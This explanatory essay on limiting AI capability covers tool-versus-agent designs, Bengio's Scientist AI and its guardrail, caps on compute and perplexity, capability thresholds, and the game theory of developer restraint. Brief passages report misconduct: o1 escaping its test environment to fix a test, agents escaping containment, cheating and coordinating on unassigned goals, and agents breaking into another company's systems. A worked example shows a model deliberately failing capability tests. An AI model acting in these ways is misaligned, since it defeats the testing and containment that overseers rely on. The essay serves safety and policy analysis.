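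The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Fable 5. Other experts doubted this because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only a few weeks, which is very little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. If Kratsios was right, the filter against distillation failed. If he was wrong, Moonshot got that close without distilling Fable 5, and no filter on Fable 5 could have prevented it.

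## Building tools and narrow systems instead of general agents

The filters on Fable 5 leave every skill in the model and are meant to block some people from using some of them. Developers could instead build narrow systems. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any chemist can't run a company or copy itself to another server, however good its predictions get.

### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

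In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks the danger lies in one system having all three at or above the level of top human experts, because that combination would let machines replace people outright. A system with only one or two of these properties could be extremely capable and still stay under human control.

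The ratings below apply his definitions to five kinds of system.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low | Low | Superhuman at chess |
| Protein-structure model (such as AlphaFold) | Low | Low | Superhuman at one kind of prediction |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Roughly a human driver's |
| Chatbot | Low | High | Expert on many questions |
| Coding agent | Fairly high | Fairly high | Expert at many programming tasks |

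Narrow systems have limited goals, and their developers also know what kinds of things they will do. A chess engine may play a move that no grandmaster expected, but it will only play chess. A general model's developers can't be sure which subjects it will be good at or what kinds of things it will do, so they don't know what to guard against.

Coding agents are hard to classify. In March 2025, Aguirre listed advanced coding assistants as examples of tools, but they have since become much more autonomous. The same model can run a coding agent or answer questions in a chat window. The two rows of the table differ mainly in the software around the model, so developers can easily withhold autonomy or restore it.

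His scheme also doesn't say how much of each property is too much. His definition of a tool allows general-purpose AI that competes with ordinary people, as long as someone can guarantee control of it. A regulator would need something easier to measure, so the chapter *How to not build AGI* turns to limits on computing hardware.

### Removing actions, long-term goals or knowledge of people

Holden Karnofsky proposed "tool AI" in 2012. A tool works out the best action and shows the user the answer and the reasoning, whereas an agent takes the action itself. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because the driver can ignore the route, while a self-driving car follows it.

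Removing a system's ability to act directly doesn't help much if it can act through its reader. The online discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* considers a system that has to get rid of a disease and does so by writing a report so terrifying that the patient kills himself. One commenter replied that a real tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents the answer, so that the wording doesn't help make the prediction come true. But he admitted that the more precisely he drew the line between tools and agents, the less sure he was that most powerful AI would fall on the tool side.

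Eric Drexler's 2019 proposal, comprehensive AI services, replaces the single agent with open-ended goals with a large collection of systems for people to use. Each system does a bounded job, such as translating a contract or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some of the services develop new services. Together they would be able to do almost anything, but none would need long-term plans. Drexler didn't claim that this makes agents harmless, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a passage saying that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted.

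Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a third design in 2020, in which developers train a model only on mathematics, science and engineering so that it doesn't learn about people. A model without knowledge of human psychology should be much less able to deceive or manipulate anyone, and the developers would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about people. This is data filtering on a huge scale, but it removes material about people and keeps the kind of science that other filters remove, such as virology. The model could therefore be very good at designing a battery or a pathogen but useless at managing a team. Even a thorough filter might miss some information about people, since papers on medicine or road design reveal a fair amount about them.

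### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and aims to limit the first two while increasing intelligence. In Aguirre's terms, a Scientist AI would be highly intelligent and highly general, with as little autonomy as possible.

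The design centers on a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the Predictor without giving it goals.

Software first rewrites the training text. If a company's website says that a drug cures migraine, the text becomes "the company's website claimed that the drug cures migraine". The Predictor separately estimates whether the drug works, based on how well that would explain this claim and all the other evidence. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. The Predictor can then learn that people flatter, lie and fear death without learning to do so itself, whereas an ordinary language model learns by continuing the text as its writers would have.

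The other requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, if depositors believe a forecaster, either "there will be a bank run" or "there won't be a bank run" may come true once published. Training that rewarded published forecasts for coming true would favor whichever one most reliably fulfilled itself. Bengio and colleagues instead train the Predictor on a fixed dataset. The Predictor can work out what would follow from publishing each forecast, but separate code chooses between them, using rules that people can audit.

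Similar code handles any other actions, such as using tools, and a guardrail checks each answer before release. If $p_1$ is the predicted probability of some specified harm when the system releases the answer, and $p_0$ is the probability when it doesn't, the guardrail calculates

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. An answer that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 has a $\Delta$ of about 4.6. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold it. But 100 answers that each add 0.1 would all pass, and if their effects added up, they would multiply the odds of harm about 22,000 times. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a series of answers needs a check of its own.

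They also offer a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with any given level of error, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many safety judgments to be wrong in the same direction, and $C$ to be small because nothing in training rewards harm.

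Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 risky replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. But real mistakes often have a common cause. One false belief about how vulnerable people react to flattery could produce all 10,000, and the share would then be close to 1%. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the 10<sup>−20,000</sup> figure does, and nobody can currently calculate $R$ or $C$. Testers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them would be little evidence that $R$ is small enough.

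LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agents that somebody builds on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) concludes that a Scientist AI would still need independent verification and operational controls.

Most of the design hasn't been built. Bengio and colleagues list what the text-rewriting software must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm, and they leave experiments to future work. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the organization had about 40 staff that month and hadn't decided what its product would be. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November, gives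 2027 as the expected date for the first working products, beginning with a guardrail that monitors models such as Claude and Gemini.

In an experiment published by LawZero, existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often tell which sentence researchers had picked when they disturbed the models' internal signals. This bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the experiment did not test whether a Scientist AI would be honest.

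### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the best-known case against all such designs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful. A tool can only use what people give it, while an agent can choose which examples to learn from, run an experiment to settle a doubt, and decide when a problem deserves more thought.

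The argument about learning has held up well in some fields, such as coding and mathematics, where much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning. But a model that learned by acting doesn't have to act once it is in use. A mathematician can use one just to check proofs, for example. AlphaFold is a different kind of counterexample, because it learned to predict protein structures from examples and never had to pursue a goal.

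The economic argument for agents is harder to answer. Suppose a job takes 200 steps of five seconds each, so an agent finishes it in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving every step, the job takes nearly two hours, and the person can do nothing else meanwhile. Someone who trusts the system will soon approve steps without reading them, and the tool will then be operating as an agent.

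Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's concession that most leading laboratories are still betting on autonomous agents because they want quick profits and lower costs. LawZero itself is now researching agentic extensions of its Predictor. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says LawZero's guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would take as much computing power as the leading companies use.

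These arguments are all about competition, so they give a company a reason to abandon tools without showing that tools are dangerous. If every developer kept to tools, none would lose customers to an agent, and the world would simply get some things later or at a higher price.

### Dangers that would remain without competition

Other objections would hold even if every developer tried to build only tools. One is that developers might end up with something else. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), a companion to a book on AI risk, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described worse, more recent cases, in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had worked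 together toward goals nobody had given them. The objection is strong against calling a general model a tool after heavy reinforcement learning, but weak against calling a chess engine one. Scientist AI's training rules are an attempt to address it.

*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool may recommend that it be given more control. If a city asks for the best plan to reduce traffic, the plan that puts the AI in charge of the lights will probably beat every plan that leaves them to officials. The city can refuse, or tell the tool to leave out such plans. The objection is therefore more about users than about the tool, but users who have received good advice for years may not refuse.

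Users can also assemble an agent themselves by writing a short program that connects separate services, such as a planner, a programmer and a web browser, and repeatedly passes each one's output to the next. A company can block such loops on its own servers, but not in downloaded copies. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that the danger isn't specific to tools, because anyone who can build a well-behaved general system can probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one. That is a fair defense of research on tools, but it also means that building tools doesn't impose a capability ceiling unless somebody controls what people build with them.

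*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the possibility that tools which plan very well would make the first agents more dangerous by giving them ready-made plans. It tentatively suggests speeding up the development of agents and slowing down that of tools. This worry may have been reasonable when agents barely worked, but companies now run tens of thousands of them, so there is much less unused planning skill for a first agent to pick up.

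The most serious safety objection is that people can misuse narrow systems, even ones that nobody would call agents. A protein model has low autonomy and low generality, the combination that looks safest in Aguirre's scheme, but a person who wants a weapon can supply the autonomy and generality it lacks. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left viral data out of their training because of this risk. Making a system narrow helps prevent it from taking over, but does very little to prevent misuse, and could increase the danger of misuse if the system specializes in a dangerous subject.

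### What narrow systems have delivered

AlphaFold earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so narrow systems can clearly do first-rate work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) gives a different kind of example, from mathematics and program search, in which software generates huge numbers of candidate solutions, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. This method has improved the known bounds on problems that had been open for decades. The generator may be a general language model, but the whole system works only on the problem somebody gave it.

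This works because checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, whereas a test in biology is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik reports that AI systems have produced several findings that laboratories later confirmed, but that evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. Completing that cycle would take systems that can reason over days or months, which is a reason to want more autonomy. Even so, Zitnik describes a division of labor in which scientists choose the experiments and the AI tracks what each result means for each hypothesis. That would keep the human decision where it adds the least delay, since a few minutes of thought add little to an experiment that runs for weeks.

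For office work, the market seems to be moving toward specialized products built on general models. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes a product that law firms use for research and drafting, which combines GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most powerful general model, with a legal search index and a set of instructions. On 120 legal assignments, the product met every requirement without a serious fabrication 20.8% of the time. The general model alone did so 15.0% of the time, so most of the product's ability comes from that model.

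## Choosing the quantity to cap: compute, prediction loss or test results

Specialized products get most of their ability from the general model underneath, so a limit meant to hold across products has to apply to that model. The rule also needs a number. "No model more capable than a good engineer" would be useless as a legal rule because nobody can measure that in a way both sides of a dispute would accept. The main proposals therefore cap a measurable quantity: the computation that goes into a model, how well it predicts text, or how well it does on tests of dangerous skills.

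### Caps on computation

Compute is the easiest of the three to measure. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives a good estimate. Developers know roughly what the total will be before they start, so a rule can stop a run before it produces a dangerous model.

Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* that governments begin by limiting the total computation that goes into a model's output to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the rate at which the model runs to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. No system had used 10<sup>27</sup> operations when he published the essay in March 2025, so developers could have kept using more computation for a while. They would have to report their totals once they reached 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which he equates to about 1,000 H100 chips.

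The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>), both already public in 2025.

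The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At Aguirre's rate of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per chip, 16 H100s running continuously would take a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A small group could therefore do minor training runs in private, but a banned run would be very slow.

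| Rule | Training compute (operations) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, lower threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, upper threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Extra duties for the developer |
| Aguirre, reporting threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | Reports to a regulator |
| US executive order of 2023 (since rescinded) | 10<sup>26</sup> | Reports to the government |
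| Aguirre, cap | 10<sup>27</sup> | Ban |

The EU and US thresholds are the only ones here that governments adopted, and neither is a cap. The EU's act classes a general-purpose model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations as one with "systemic risk", but its developer may keep training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists further proposals from academics and campaigners, ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. Aguirre's cap is a million times the lowest of these. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because, they admit, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

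Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. By his count, AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, so a cap aimed at general systems would not restrict a narrow system of that size, even one that designed toxins. He also expects developers under a cap to use perhaps half of their allowed compute for general pretraining and the rest to make the model superhuman in a few fields.

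### How better methods erode a compute cap

A fixed cap permits more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a run at the cap is worth $g^t$ times as much as it is today. It matches a present-day run with 100 times its compute after

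$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. Estimates of $g$ vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 6. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5. His preferred source measures how fast the computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, which is about 3.2-fold a year.

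*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one scale of capability, estimates how much of each model's score its training compute explains, and attributes the rest to better methods. Among the models with the best methods of their time, this gives a central estimate of 9, with a range from 3 to 40. The range is wide partly because the estimate depends on how much capability extra compute adds, which varies between model families.

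| Yearly gain in efficiency | Source | Years until a capped run matches 100 times its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 5.0 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 6× | *From AGI to ASI* | 2.6 |
| 9× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central | 2.1 |
| 40× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, highest | 1.2 |

The disagreement has a limited effect because the time depends on the logarithm of $g$. A rate of 16 would give 1.7 years, and a rate of 60, which is higher than any in the table, would give 1.1 years. At any of these rates, a cap that nobody lowers becomes ineffective within about five years.

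MIRI's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years a run small enough to need no approval would match one that the treaty now bans, and 16 chips in a private office could complete such a small run in a week. Lowering the thresholds each year would offset these gains for a time, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues don't think that would be acceptable even if it worked. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows medium-sized runs to use only approved methods.

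An average rate of progress also doesn't show sudden jumps. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator who reviewed the cap once a year could miss a jump of that size until after somebody had used it.

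### Whether a cap would slow the gains

The formula assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as they did without one, but they might not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that newer methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models comes to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year. For training runs of only 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the gain over the same period could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year.

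This suggests that part of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and a cap would end that growth. But MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a hundred million times 10<sup>16</sup>, so developers working just under it would already get most of the benefit of methods such as the transformer. The result is a better reason to expect the gains to slow somewhat than to expect them to stop.

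A cap could also slow the search for new methods, since researchers couldn't test their ideas on the largest models. How much this matters depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. AI systems that do research could counteract this by finding more improvements per experiment.

Tadepalli's model deals with a related case. It asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computers and a fixed number of human researchers. That requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, and each unit of compute to yield more research fast enough. He tests the second condition by dividing the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research effort, both in natural logarithms:

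$$r = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07$$

If $r$ is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles the work that the same computers can do, which is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort. If $r$ is below 1, progress slows. The 95% range for $r$ runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so we can't tell from the data which case holds. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, but he declines to treat that share as a probability.

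The model leaves out the compute-heavy experiments that a cap would restrict most directly. It also fixes the total stock of computers, whereas the caps above limit single runs and would let a company buy more machines for its AI researchers. So the model can't be used to predict how fast a capped industry would progress, but its results make it risky to assume that limiting hardware would be enough.

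A cap on the compute used in a training run would remove a large part of current growth in effective compute, even if it slowed nothing else. *From AGI to ASI* breaks the yearly increase into better hardware (1.5-fold), more spending (2.5-fold) and better methods (3-fold), which multiply to about 11-fold. With the cap in place, only the 3-fold yearly growth from better methods would remain. A regulator could use this delay to find a better quantity to cap.

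### Measuring prediction instead

A limit on the result of pretraining would not erode in the same way. Developers can measure that result as log-perplexity, a model's average error at predicting the next token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. If the next three tokens of a text had probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, their negative logarithms would be 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and $L$ would be their average, 1.07. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, here about 2.9, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had faced three equally likely tokens each time. A better model might give the third token a probability of 0.2, which would lower $L$ to 0.84 and the perplexity to 2.3.

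In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a log-perplexity that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI systems better. One improvement that would qualify is a successor to the current method, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Pachocki expects that method to get worse as models improve.

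Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which the company measures on part of its internal code that it keeps out of training. The middle column below assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
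| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Expected next, with unknown new abilities |

Pachocki favors this measure because OpenAI has tracked it for years while other tests fell out of use. GPT-4 did so well on the tests that suited GPT-3 that they were of little further use, but its prediction error could still fall. The measure also accounts for better pretraining methods. A developer who finds a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the computation still has to stop there. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI systems could produce many such methods in quick succession as soon as 2027, much as they recently did with mathematical results.

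The OpenAI scientist who proposed the limits named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea of common limits.

### What a loss limit would have allowed

OpenAI's own chart provides a test of the proposal. Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 not to train any model to a lower perplexity than GPT-4's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, is close to GPT-4 on the chart. GPT-5.2 was a reasoning model and could do far more, so the agreement would have allowed nearly all of the progress of those years. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely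 from post-training and reasoning.

Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason before it answers makes it much more capable without improving its prediction of text. A limit on how well a model predicts text would therefore not restrict improvements made after pretraining.

Part of the closeness could be measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and a new one into 200. A model with a total error of 225 on the passage has an error of 0.90 per token with the old tokenizer and 1.13 with the new one, although it predicts the passage equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix this. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the chart is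 an artifact too. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's sample of held-out data is small.

Comparing companies is harder, which Pachocki admits and Microsoft's head of AI raised as an objection. Every developer uses a different mix of training data, and a model trained on a lot of code will predict OpenAI's code better than an equally able model trained mostly on law and medicine. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that no other laboratory has published comparable figures.

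A binding limit would make this worse, because developers would have a reason to cheat by raising their measured error instead of lowering it. A developer who wanted to continue could keep the error high by leaving text like the test text out of its training data. Pachocki mentions a case of the same effect without any cheating, in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code much worse than their general ability would suggest because of what OpenAI trained them on. An inspector could make the trick harder by testing on a broad and secret mixture of texts.

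According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers raised a different objection, that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity doesn't always favor the more accurate of two models. A more confident model gets a better score only if its accuracy has risen enough to match its confidence. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a cautious model might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 eight times and 0.4 twice. It gets eight right, and its log-perplexity is 0.59. A confident model might give the right answer a probability of 0.999 nine times and 0.001 once. It gets nine right, but its one confident mistake raises its log-perplexity to 0.69, which is worse. This is a reason to distrust small differences in the score, but a weaker reason to distrust a fall from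 0.99 to 0.76.

Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so prediction loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.60 for OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is more than a third of the reduction still possible. If it is 0.30, the same fall is only 13%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so a limit that looks only slightly too loose could allow much more ability than intended.

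The most basic difficulty is that developers can't tell from the score what a model can do. Pachocki writes that it wasn't at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Developers who agreed to stop at 0.70 would be guessing that the dangerous abilities appear only below that score.

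Ajeya Cotra of METR still called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, and Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish it. He suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same family. Developers could then promise to pause after a set improvement on their own previous model. This avoids comparisons between companies, but lets whoever is ahead stay ahead.

### Capability thresholds

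A limit based on test results comes closest to what people are worried about. It usually takes the form of an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has some dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not. At the end of 2024, three companies (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had fairly detailed policies of this kind and sixteen had announced plans for them, according to Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

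Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the promise a tripwire. He suggests six, including advising an amateur on how to make and release a weapon of mass destruction, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws, and automating AI research. He wants each to have a realistic route to damage on the scale of tens of billions of dollars or more. He also wants each to need safeguards that take a long time to prepare, because a company could fix an easier problem at once.

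An OpenAI model crossed such a threshold in 2026. Critical is the highest cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

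The threshold therefore changed who could use the skill and how carefully OpenAI handled the model, but it didn't stop OpenAI from building the model. If-then commitments usually impose a ceiling only while safeguards are missing, and in a voluntary policy the company itself judges when the safeguards are good enough. Pachocki's proposal has the same form, with a prediction score as the "if" and better monitoring as the "then".

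### When tests stop giving an answer

An easy test can show that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses can't guide an amateur through making one, but a model that answers them all may or may not be able to. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that the companies relied mostly on such easy tests, which would stop being reassuring as models improved. Strong models now get top scores on many tests, as Anthropic's models have on flaw-finding tests, and such scores can't distinguish a model just past the threshold from one far beyond it.

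His remedy is what he calls a limit evaluation, the hardest test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, the model would try to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making a weapon. If it succeeds, the company should assume that the model may well have the dangerous capability, since no harder test is available. Such a test is slow and expensive, so its main use may be as a standard for cheaper tests, which are worth running only if a model that fails them would also fail the hard one.

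Vague thresholds are hard to apply even with good tests. OpenAI's policy at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for people with basic training. Two honest testers could watch the same amateur finish the same task somewhat faster and disagree about whether the improvement was meaningful. A usable threshold would have to specify the task, the kind of person, the tools, and the success rate that counts as crossing it.

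Poor elicitation can also hide a capability. A safety test run with the wrong settings, like the two that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, would give false reassurance.

A model that recognizes a test might do worse on purpose, and Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing tests. For example, a tester might think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous skill or lack it. If a model with the skill passes the test 95% of the time and a model without it always fails, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the skill from 50% to about 5%. But if a model with the skill would deliberately fail 40% of the time, it passes only 57% of the time. The chance that it has the skill is then still 30% after a failure, so the same result is much weaker evidence that the skill is absent. Further training on the task can help to expose a model that is holding back, for the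 same reason that it exposes knowledge that unlearning has hidden but not removed.

Tests also come late, because a developer has to build at least an early version of the model before testing it. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason not to wait for a warning sign, since if running a model can do great harm, every copy needs controls. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a model will be under great pressure to use it. Regular tests during training reduce the problem. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, it grows about 1.8 times between tests held every three months, so a developer on that schedule should stop at least a factor of 1.8 below the level it fears.

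### Using more than one measure

Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and combining measures makes sense because they fail in different ways. Compute works well for deciding whom to inspect, since an inspector can count chips without seeing the model. Developers could then repeat their full set of dangerous-capability tests when prediction error falls, even if the fall came from a method that used little compute. Permission to continue would depend on the test results.

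Capping compute, prediction loss and test results together would still leave a gap. A developer can make an existing base model much more capable through reinforcement learning or better tools. This may add little to the total compute, and it leaves the base model's prediction loss unchanged. Only the tests would detect the change, so a model that could hide its abilities from testers would get past all three caps.

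| Measure | When the result is known | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods, small specialized models, and gains from longer reasoning |
| Prediction loss | During pretraining | Gains from post-training, reasoning and tools; which abilities will appear; differences between companies' data |
| Test results | Once a version of the model exists | Skills that nobody tests or manages to draw out, differences above the top score, and models that hold back |

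## Making a limit hold among competing companies and states

Even if danger could be measured perfectly, a limit would restrain only the developers who agreed to stop at it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both want limits on the strongest models, but their companies keep building stronger models.

### Two games between developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back and continuing at full speed. In the table, higher numbers are better outcomes, and A's number comes first.

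| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by holding back. So A continues either way, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it. Something, such as a fine, has to change the payoffs.

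Now suppose that each developer would rather share a careful industry than win a reckless race.

| | B holds back | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version, called an assurance game, holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back, and continuing is still the best reply to one who continues. If A thinks B will hold back with probability $p$, A should hold back when

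$$4p > 3p + (1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above one half. Promises and inspections can work here because they raise $p$. More players make it harder. If six companies are involved and one defector spoils everything, the chance that the other five all keep their word must exceed one half. If they decide independently, each has to be about 87% reliable.

Much of the difference between the games comes from how dangerous a developer thinks the race is. In the first table, continuing alone is worth 4. If continuing alone has a probability $q$ of ending in a disaster that leaves the winner nothing, its value falls to $4(1-q)$, which is less than 3 once $q$ passes 25%. Two companies in the same market can therefore be playing different games if one is more worried about disaster than the other.

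The payoffs can also change without a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and having them tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, he writes. If holding back earned a company more than 1 extra point in recruits and customers, it would be the better choice even in the first table. Such gains may be enough to justify publishing a safety report, which takes little effort, but are much less likely to justify stopping for a year.

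### Which game the companies are playing

How a company acts when nothing forces it to hold back is better evidence of which table applies than its calls for regulation. Developers do better under joint restraint than in a joint race in both tables, so a selfish developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want a law that bound everyone.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, because its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. Its situation therefore differed from a pure prisoner's dilemma, in which pausing alone is a mistake.

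OpenAI's leaders at least talk as if they are in an assurance game. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, days later, Altman told staff about possibly coordinating a pause with rivals.

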